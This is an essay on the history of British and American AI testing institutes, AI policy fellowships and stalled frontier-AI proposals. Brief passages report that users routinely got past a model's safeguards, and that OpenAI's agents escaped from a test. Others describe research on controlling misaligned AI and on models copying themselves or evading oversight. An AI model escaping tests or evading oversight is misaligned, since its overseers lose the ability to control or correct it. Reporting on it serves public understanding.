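Whittlestone and Clark had argued in 2021 that governments should measure AI themselves. They favored doing most of the work in-house because officials would get measurements suited to their decisions, the public sector would gain staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments, and governments would depend less on outsiders. Whittlestone and Clark expected that if governments did nothing, companies would get further ahead of officials in their knowledge of AI, and lawmakers would write hurried, imprecise laws after unpleasant surprises.

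Mian gave the committee similar reasons for the institute. He said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", that commercial pressure might make them rush their tests, and that evaluation was a young science that needed public money. He did not mention the 2021 paper, and an official could easily have thought of these reasons without reading it.

The paper's ideas did have ways to reach officials, though. Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote it, became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the British think tank that had worked on nuclear command (GovAI, *Jess Whittlestone*). CLTR's *Our Work* page lists a set of AI policy proposals from September 2022 and a submission that November to an inquiry on AI governance, both before or within days of ChatGPT's release. CLTR also advised the science department on regulating frontier AI, but its list does not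 include a proposal for a testing institute. This is good evidence that researchers were in regular contact with the right officials, but weak evidence that the idea for a testing institute came from them.

A proposal that looks much more like the institute came out in June 2023. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report published by the former prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague, recommended a national laboratory called Sentinel. Sentinel would test the most capable models, develop ways to control them, and eventually become the "brain" of an international regulator, according to an extract posted online as *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*. The table compares the two proposals with the institute that Sunak launched.

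| | Whittlestone and Clark, 2021 | Macon-Cooney and colleagues, June 2023 | The institute, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it studies | AI products in use, and progress in research | The most capable models | The most capable models |
| Access to models | Whatever an ordinary customer can get | Code and other details, by promise or by law | Unreleased models, by promise |
| Who runs it | Government, with some outside contractors | A technical expert, such as the head of an AI company | An investor as chair, with a civil servant as director |
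| Money | Small pilot projects to begin with | DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a yardstick | About £50 million a year |

Sentinel matches the institute better, but it can't be the origin, because the government had announced the taskforce three months earlier and Sunak had obtained the promises of access in May. The report also recommended that the taskforce answer directly to the prime minister, but Sunak and Donelan had largely announced this in April. The report may have strengthened the case for a permanent laboratory. It warned that funding nothing would be better than funding something too small to matter globally, which turned out to be too pessimistic. Testing a model costs far less than building one, and the institute soon mattered with about a twentieth of DeepMind's old budget.

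Hogarth's essay probably helped him get the job of chair, but it did not propose a testing institute either. He had wanted public hearings and merged laboratories, but as chair he built a research team that depended on private agreements with the companies he had criticised.

The 2021 paper came early enough, but it did not ask for the privileged access the institute depends on. The testing method came from ARC Evals and the companies. The easiest explanation for the decision to act in 2023 is the combination of ChatGPT, the public warnings and Sunak's ambition. After he decided, most of the people who knew how to do the work came from the research community.

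### Building the institute

Sunak's agreement with the companies was vague. Officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them study the networks directly. The companies refused, because handing their most valuable property to one government would make it harder to refuse others. The officials soon found they could run their planned tests through a chat window. They dropped the request and, TIME reports, privately admitted it had been a mistake.

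The testers also worried that if a company saw their questions, it could train its model to pass. As a compromise, the companies keep no logs of the institute's tests, and the testers put no classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that the testers instead ask about a harmless virus, because a model that can give detailed laboratory advice on that could do the same for a dangerous one.

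The AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its fourth progress report. It opened an office in San Francisco, close to the AI companies. That month it released Inspect, free model-testing software that other governments and several AI developers now use.

Ilott and Leung reported in *Our First Year* in November 2024 that the institute had tested 16 models. It tested at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute and its US counterpart jointly tested a version of Claude and found that people could "routinely" get round the model's safeguards.

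Ilott and Leung cautioned that testing a model did not certify it as safe. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all risks, and that some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies. The institute often did not disclose its results or whether a company had acted on them, so outsiders could see that it had become good at testing but not whether the testing had made any model safer.

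### The American institute and the network

The United States announced its own AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Whittlestone and Clark had cited NIST in 2021 as an example to follow, because it had tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. The American institute was therefore closer to what their paper proposed than the earlier British one was, at least in its place within government.

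The American institute had little money. TIME put the British budget at about ten times the American one, which implies an American budget of roughly $13 million, and described the American offices as "moldy". But the major AI companies were in the United States. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and in August OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the American institute early access to their models. In October, President Biden told the institute to test new frontier models for national security risks and to work with the National Security Agency (NSA) on classified tests.

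Other governments followed, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2025 the AI Security Institute reported on a joint exercise that tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Exercises like this help countries get the same results when they test the same model, but don't commit any country to act on those results.

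### Safety becomes security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in Britain's new Labour government, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the policy change as a sharp turn with major consequences for AI safety worldwide.

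Under Kyle, the institute would no longer do research on bias. In 2023 Clifford had told the committee that unfair bias counted as a safety risk, and at Bletchley the institute had shown ministers a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

Research on extreme risks continued almost unchanged after the institute was renamed. The AI Security Institute still studies alignment, how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, and whether models can copy themselves or escape human oversight. It also kept its staff, its access to models and its test software. The change therefore mattered less to people worried mainly about catastrophe than to people worried about discrimination, who lost a public laboratory working on that problem.

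The American change went further. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that earlier officials had used national security as an excuse for regulation. CAISI stayed at NIST, kept its voluntary agreements with companies, and still tests whether AI systems can help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess the AI systems of America's rivals and to resist foreign rules that he thought would burden American companies. These changes left it poorly placed to lead an international movement for AI safety. In December 2025 the network's members also dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

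CAISI has also had to share its work with better-funded agencies. Under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the NSA sets the standard for the most dangerous models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside will check those decisions. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. An $84 million budget would be more than six times what TIME's comparison implies for 2024.

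### Access that others can withdraw

Critics have said from the beginning that an institute without legal powers can do only what the companies allow. Clifford conceded this a week after the summit, when he told the committee that the nine companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". TIME wrote that from one angle the institute looked like "a taxpayer-funded helper" to some very rich companies. The institute also had a reason to go easy on them. Irving said it wanted to preserve its relationships with the laboratories, which was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

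In response, the government promised a law in 2024. Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the most powerful AI, and Ilott and Leung wrote that November that ministers planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that, two years later, the institute still cannot compel a company to share a model.

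The institute had been one of a handful of organisations to test Anthropic's Mythos before release. It first lost access in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable. The companies had not chosen to end the access, and everyone else lost it too, for about three weeks.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. This answered Conner's question about whether a company taking part in the secret American framework could still share a model with a foreign government. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a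 blunter reason: "Because they're American companies."

The request lasted 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted as a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. But Washington may not have been the only obstacle, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted September's refusal as Anthropic's second in a month.

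A British law would have been only a partial remedy. Parliament could require companies to submit their AI models for testing before selling them in Britain. But if the White House told a company not to comply, the company would have to defy one government or the other, and Britain is the smaller market. Critics in 2023 were right that the institute depended on goodwill. They were mostly thinking of the companies, but it also needed the goodwill of the US government.

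The reply to the critics is that legal powers would have been little use without people who could exercise them. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get AI right, and Hogarth quoted this to explain why he was hiring. A regulator with one frontier AI researcher could have demanded a model but would have had very little idea what to do with it. Companies also take the institute seriously because of its staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and Coleman and Lawrence think it got to test Mythos because of its expertise.

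This is a convincing defence of Britain's decision to recruit experts before giving the institute powers. But the institute has had capable staff since 2024, so a shortage of experts no longer explains why it has no powers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also propose reducing the AI Security Institute's dependence on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers and to study problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. The institute can already do some work without anyone's permission. It recently compared the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with that of the best closed models. It found the open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It can use such comparisons to estimate how soon criminals will have a model as good as today's best, but not to warn the government about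 an unreleased model.

A separate body has meanwhile taken up the original aims of 2023. In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department and created an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, again modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. Ilott runs it, and its work includes spreading AI through the civil service.

Coleman and Lawrence want it to make sure Britain can't lose access to advanced AI again. They think it should offer American companies good terms for building data centres in Britain in return for guaranteed access, and develop technology to check whether the United States and China are keeping to any future agreement to slow AI down. The companies may be hard to persuade. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre is worth 19% less in Britain than in the United States, mostly because it takes ten months longer to connect to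 the grid.

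## Policy fellowships: how researchers enter government

Ian Hogarth had to recruit the researchers for Britain's AI taskforce in weeks, because the science department had almost none. Policy fellowships can do some of that recruiting in advance. An outside organisation trains or pays an expert to work in a government office or think tank for a fixed time, usually hoping that the expert will stay in policy.

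The US Congress has a similar shortage. Irwin reported in October that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI (*Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, 2026). Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first. In other offices, one staffer handles AI alongside several other subjects, and technical knowledge mostly comes from committee staff. Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle most AI legislation.

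### From application to desk

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2022, places experts on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the institute's call for applications to its 2027 fellowship. The call describes each step.

Applicants answer written questions, do interviews, provide references, and complete a short paid work test. They should know a technology well but don't need policy experience. From January to March, those selected take a part-time online course on how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In April and May they look for a host, which can be a federal agency, a congressional office or committee, or a think tank. Horizon introduces them to potential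 hosts and helps them prepare for interviews. Each host decides whether to make an offer, and most fellows receive several.

Horizon pays its fellows' salaries, so an office that would never spend its own budget on an AI specialist may well accept one at no cost. An ordinary fellow, who typically has a doctorate or at least three years' experience, gets $130,000 a year, plus $17,000 in place of benefits and $3,000 for professional development, for a total of $150,000. Junior fellows have a base salary of $78,000 and can work only at think tanks. Senior fellows, a new category, have about 12 or more years' experience and get at least $190,000.

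The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows universities and nonprofits to lend staff to the government, and the lender doesn't always bear the cost. When Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the Biden White House, Georgetown University kept paying him and the government reimbursed it every month, according to records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Donors cover the cost of Horizon's fellows.

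The host directs a fellow's work, which in Congress can include writing laws. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that fellows would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues". Politico quoted the page in its October 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which most later critics of the fellowship have drawn on.

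A placement lasts six months for junior fellows and a year for the others, who may be able to stay for a second term. Horizon says more than 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. Some work at the State Department or the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

### Horizon, TechCongress and GovAI

Open Philanthropy started the programme as its Technology Policy Fellowship. Horizon's founders ran it as consultants until they had their own legal entity. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a recent job advertisement that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest group so far.

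TechCongress, a separate programme, places technologists with members of Congress from both parties. According to Longterm Wiki, it has had 123 fellows and was looking for up to 20 more for 2026.

GovAI mainly trains researchers. Its Seasonal Fellows spend three months on a supervised research project. In 2025 it hosted two groups in London and its first in Washington, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The report gives two different totals for the year's fellows, 81 and 74. Applications rose from 9,700 in 2024 to 18,000 in 2025, so GovAI accepted roughly one in 220. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a second Washington group, which ran from June to August 2026.

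GovAI also offers a European route into government. It supported 15 Research Scholars in 2025. Scholars normally spend a year at GovAI, which can second them to an official body part-time or full-time. Recent hosts include the British science department and the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, where two people worked in its unit on long-term trends.

| | Where fellows work | What they do | Size |
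|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | Whatever the host assigns | More than 80 since 2022, and 35 more in 2026 |
| TechCongress | Congressional offices | Advise on technology | 123 so far |
| GovAI Seasonal Fellowship | GovAI, in London or Washington | A supervised research project | 81 in 2025 |
| GovAI Research Scholars | GovAI, with some secondments | Research, and in some cases official work | 15 in 2025 |

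About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. Recent fellows and scholars have gone to the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the US Senate.

GovAI has also noticed growing demand for people who don't do research. In 2026 it began trying out a track for people with experience in areas such as communications, events and issue advocacy. Green-Lowe had complained the year before that the field had too few advocates relative to researchers, and a research institute's decision to train some supports his view.

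### What a placement rate measures

These figures show that fellows fill posts, but not that they changed any law or regulation, or even that the fellowship got them the job. The programmes pick people who were likely to succeed anyway. Someone who beats 200 other applicants for a place at GovAI, for example, probably had good prospects without it. Horizon's interviews and work test presumably screen out applicants whom no office would take, which would help explain its matching rate of nearly 100%.

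A fellowship programme's effect on careers is the share of fellows who work in policy afterwards minus the share who would have done so without the fellowship. If these shares are 90% and 30%, every 100 fellowships add 60 people to policy work, and at $150,000 a fellowship each addition costs $250,000. If the second share is 80%, they add only ten people, at $1.5 million each. Horizon publishes the first share, but nobody can observe the second directly. A programme could estimate it by following the finalists it narrowly rejected. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers, which would be much more informative if it included a few hundred such finalists.

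Horizon's 90% and GovAI's 60% also measure different things. Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government, while GovAI counts only longer-term work in AI governance, so GovAI's programme may be equally successful despite its lower figure.

*Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, said it was "too early to confidently evaluate" Horizon's effect on careers. Every fellow interviewed said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service, and everyone who had finished the fellowship was still working in public service at the time. But Horizon had chosen and paid these fellows, and the review had no comparison group. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also funds fellows in Congress, and a count of its alumni would need a similar comparison group before anyone could credit the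 fellowship with their careers.

### Who wrote the bill?

Showing that a fellow changed a particular text would require a draft, a memo or a colleague willing to say so. Public accounts rarely include such evidence, partly because congressional staff work in their member's name.

Politico found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Photographs showed at least two fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was working with Josh Hawley on a proposal to require companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the proposal. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with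 AI policy, and Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides.

In a later case, Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer their best products to American customers before foreign ones. The Senate added the text to its version of the annual defence bill. Banks's office didn't answer when a reporter asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The fellow was working in Banks's office at the time, but a Republican senator who worries about China would probably favour such a bill anyway.

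Horizon's own profiles are a little more specific. One describes a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls". Another describes a fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security who studied whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both fellows received offers to stay in government. Neither profile, as quoted by the Examiner, connects the fellow to a clause in a rule. Horizon's fellows could not have started the chip controls, because Biden had approved the first ones by early 2022, the year Horizon was founded.

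Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, is the strongest example of a researcher helping to write a rule, and he did it without a fellowship. While on GovAI's staff, he served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, working on the part that deals with the most powerful models. His role was official and public, so his route into policy is far easier to trace than any of the fellows', though it is still unclear which words were his.

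It is even harder to establish whether policy would have been different without fellows. Moran's record suggests that some of it would have been the same. Before he had anyone working only on AI, he introduced a bill in June 2026 to make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July co-sponsored another to make them keep the ability to shut down their models. An expert in his office might have improved the drafting, but he didn't need one to take up the subject. Fellows may have more influence on details that members never look at, where outsiders are least likely to notice it.

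### The charge that donors bought influence

Politico described the fellowship as part of a network Open Philanthropy had built across Washington with money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The network included think tanks such as CSET and RAND, which reportedly helped draft Biden's AI order. Some critics Politico quoted objected to the network's ideas, and others to its funding.

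Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the focus on existential danger would distract lawmakers from problems AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. She also expected a licensing system to entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would turn to AI only once and would focus on "speculative science fiction" when it did.

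Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued on ethical grounds that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft bills that could benefit its backers. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Stretton concluded that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

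Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, send fellows to particular offices or select applicants for their beliefs about AI. He said offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he looked forward to a time when nobody needed such fellowships. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of the groups it funded did not share its concern about catastrophe.

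The reply about selection is only partly convincing. In a document found by Politico and last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon later dropped the wording about shared interests. But a funder can shape a programme by choosing its subjects, without testing anyone's beliefs. In November 2023, The Chronicle of Philanthropy found that most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, Open Philanthropy's main concerns in this area, and only one worked on space. Senators who wanted free help with labour law or privacy had to find it elsewhere.

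Some evidence also suggests that Horizon's fellows are not a disciplined faction. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that the fellows disagree about export controls and about effective altruism, the movement for doing good by careful calculation that inspired much of Open Philanthropy's work. Some have published essays against predictions of an AI apocalypse and against burdensome regulation. By late 2025, Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken some.

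The charge of financial self-interest is weaker. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare their smaller rivals, which many experts disputed. But Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly opposed licensing in June 2023, which would be surprising if the network existed to obtain licensing for his company. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. He no longer stands to gain personally, but the charity does unless it has sold the shares, and charities he funds also pay for people who work on AI policy.

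Horizon has other donors, but not all are easy to identify. Tax filings summarised in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024, enough to pay about 200 ordinary fellows for a year at current rates. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $6.5 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy people in technology, so the filings don't show the original donors.

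The most troubling episode in Politico's investigation involved a licensing proposal rather than fellows. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated the detailed proposal, which he said he had already shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND said he made the request because the document wasn't final. The field's critics wish it had sent Congress more proposals like this, but the secrecy prevented opponents from answering this one. Congress still hasn't passed a licensing law, so if that was what the donors wanted for their money, they didn't get it.

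### Disclosure under Biden and Trump

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an investigation into AI staff who worked in the Biden administration but were paid by outsiders. Biden's executive order on AI had required more than 100 actions, and agencies had completed all those due by then, though they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that they had made up for the lack of hires with borrowed staff, and he asked four agencies for names and documents. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* accused "large AI technology companies" of influencing policy from the inside.

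Cruz's examples don't quite support that accusation, because Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, were rich men spending their own money. His complaint about disclosure was stronger, since agencies don't have to report these staff loans to the government's personnel office. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted that government watchdogs had praised the arrangement's flexibility but warned that it lacked transparency. Horizon voluntarily publishes its fellows' names and placements, so the public knows more about them than about other people on loan.

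Buchanan says he followed every legal and ethical rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also points out that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That month David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, in Fortune). *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. Horizon's call for applicants had listed the department as an employer of its alumni two months earlier.

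Horizon kept recruiting for the executive branch despite the hostility. For 2027 it offers placements in both the executive branch and Congress, and in 2026 it also advertised an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to get experienced people into federal offices as quickly as possible. Officials can evidently attack the movement that funded the first fellows and still want staff who understand AI.

### Back to research

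Fellowships also bring knowledge of government back to research. A researcher who has worked in a ministry knows which questions it can act on, what data it holds and how short a memo has to be. GovAI says it seconds scholars to give them direct policy experience, and some of its recent papers are close to what an official might request. One explains how the US Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs, as Trump's AI Action Plan instructs it to do. GovAI also worked with the OECD, where its two secondees were placed, to survey experts on thresholds for advanced AI. GovAI doesn't say whether the secondments led to either project.

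Some of this exchange no longer requires anyone to change jobs. GovAI planned a part-time policy course for September to November 2026, in which researchers would teach congressional and executive staff about AI.

Former officials don't always go back to research. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the one frontier AI researcher Hogarth found in the British science department, co-authored a GovAI paper on infrastructure for AI agents in January 2025. By November he was working on international policy at Anthropic.

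## Proposals that stalled or are still pending

Researchers have also worked out many policies that no government or company has adopted. A proposal can fail because it is too vague, nobody promotes it, its opponents are stronger, or no event makes officials want it. Critics such as Green-Lowe mostly blame a shortage of advocates, an explanation that fits some of these six cases much better than others.

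| Proposal | How far it got | A text ready to adopt? | Serious advocacy? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause, 2020 | A research paper | No | No | Nobody took it up |
| Mandatory screening of DNA orders | Voluntary guidance | Yes | Yes, for years | No event made it urgent |
| Licensing of frontier developers, 2023 | Proposals in Congress | Yes | Yes | Opposition, then a change in the political mood |
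| Center for AI Policy's model bill, 2024 | Meetings with congressional staff | Yes | Yes, by about ten people | Money ran out before a policy window opened |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Passed, then vetoed | Yes | Yes | Opponents |
| Utah's frontier AI bill, 2026 | Died in the state Senate | Yes | Yes | The White House |

### Eleven orphans

In 2025 Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies, meaning good ideas that nobody was presenting to the people who could adopt them. They included compulsory insurance for AI developers, strict liability (under which even a careful developer pays for harm it causes), an international crisis hotline, easier visas for AI researchers, and a waiver of antitrust law so that competitors could agree on safety standards.

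In 2020, GovAI proposed the windfall clause, a company's advance promise to give away most of any extreme profits from AI. The proposal included a possible scale of payments that works like tax brackets. Five years later, according to Green-Lowe, nobody had written a sample clause for a company's charter or asked a particular company to adopt one. That supports the critics, although an advocate would have had a hard time persuading companies. OpenAI adopted a similar limit in 2019 by capping its investors' returns, but removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

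Much of what Green-Lowe found missing from the other policies is research. His own group, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), wanted developers to carry insurance but never worked out how much. He knew of no firm estimates of what it would cost to build monitoring features into chips. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, had suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, a figure that seems to come from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls. Advocates can't answer a congressional staffer's questions about these details until someone does the research. That research is practical, unlike the abstract theory Green-Lowe complains about, so his list is a better argument for changing what gets researched than for doing less research.

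One reader of the list thought only four of the eleven policies were clearly good, objecting, for example, that visas might help spies and insurance might make developers less careful. The reader also thought a field should discard most of its ideas before anyone drafts a law. Green-Lowe didn't mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but he objected to spending five or ten times as much effort on ideas as on drafting.

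Some of the stalled proposals have since found sponsors. One is the antitrust waiver that the legal research group LawAI proposed in 2021. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored a bill that would waive antitrust rules for AI companies that coordinate to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, if they give written notice first. According to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), the bill is modelled on a law that has let companies share information about hacking threats for a decade. The bill was announced two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test, too soon to have been a response. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April is a likelier cause.

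### Screening DNA orders

A company that makes DNA to order can screen each order by comparing the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. If screening is optional, a malicious customer can find a company that doesn't do it. The US government first issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010.

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie calls screening mail-order DNA "long-advocated" and notes that it appears in Trump's AI Action Plan. The delay seems to have more to do with the fact that nobody is known to have used mail-order DNA in an attack, so politicians have faced no consequences for waiting. Officials had heard of the idea and some had endorsed it, so a lack of advocates is a poor explanation, unless the advocates were too few or too quiet to make any lawmaker treat screening as a priority.

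### Licensing and the model bill

Conditions in 2023 strongly favoured licensing frontier AI developers, but Congress passed no licensing law. ChatGPT had opened a policy window, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful models. Jeff Alstott of RAND and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley were working on proposals. But the idea had prominent critics, and the federal government later turned against state rules for frontier AI because it worried about overregulation. More advocates might have helped, although licensing already had more than most ideas in the field.

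CAIP went further than most research groups and wrote a complete model bill. Congressional staff kept asking which department would run the proposed enforcement office. CAIP considered NIST, but the agency's employees said that it didn't regulate companies and didn't want to start. Green-Lowe points out that a literature review would not have revealed this. CAIP settled on a new office in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024, a month before he left office.

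CAIP failed to secure funding in 2025, about a year before Mythos changed the mood in Washington. Segerie thought its strategy was sound and doesn't know why donors didn't fund it. This is the critics' strongest case, because the bill was already written and its authors had learned what their audience wanted to know. Congress passed no law on frontier AI while CAIP had money, but with funding in 2026, the group could have promoted its bill to much more willing listeners.

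### SB 1047 and the Utah bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits before releasing a model. It would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. AI safety groups helped to sponsor the bill, and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi opposed it.

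Newsom agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed little compute strengthens this objection. But the objection is a reason to choose a better trigger, and Newsom could have asked for one before the vote. The intense lobbying against the bill probably mattered at least as much.

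SB 1047 never took effect, but it had some influence on later bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over it. It named SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Michigan as examples.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, proposed a milder bill, an AI Transparency Act, in 2026. The White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable" and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's legislature finishes its yearly session in early March, so this happened about a month before Anthropic announced Mythos. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the administration's attitude after that announcement, so Fiefia's bill came a few months too early.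 He has since unseated a state senator and can try again from the state Senate.

### Asking for the means to slow down

The proposal to pace AI development, or deliberately limit its speed, gained most from the change of mood. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the events behind it. In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on 21 July.

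A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reported that senior executives were among the signatories (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text.

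GovAI had worked on this problem three years earlier. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers pause theirs once they are notified. They resume when they have adequate protections. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It also notes that earlier calls for a moratorium had not linked a pause to test results.

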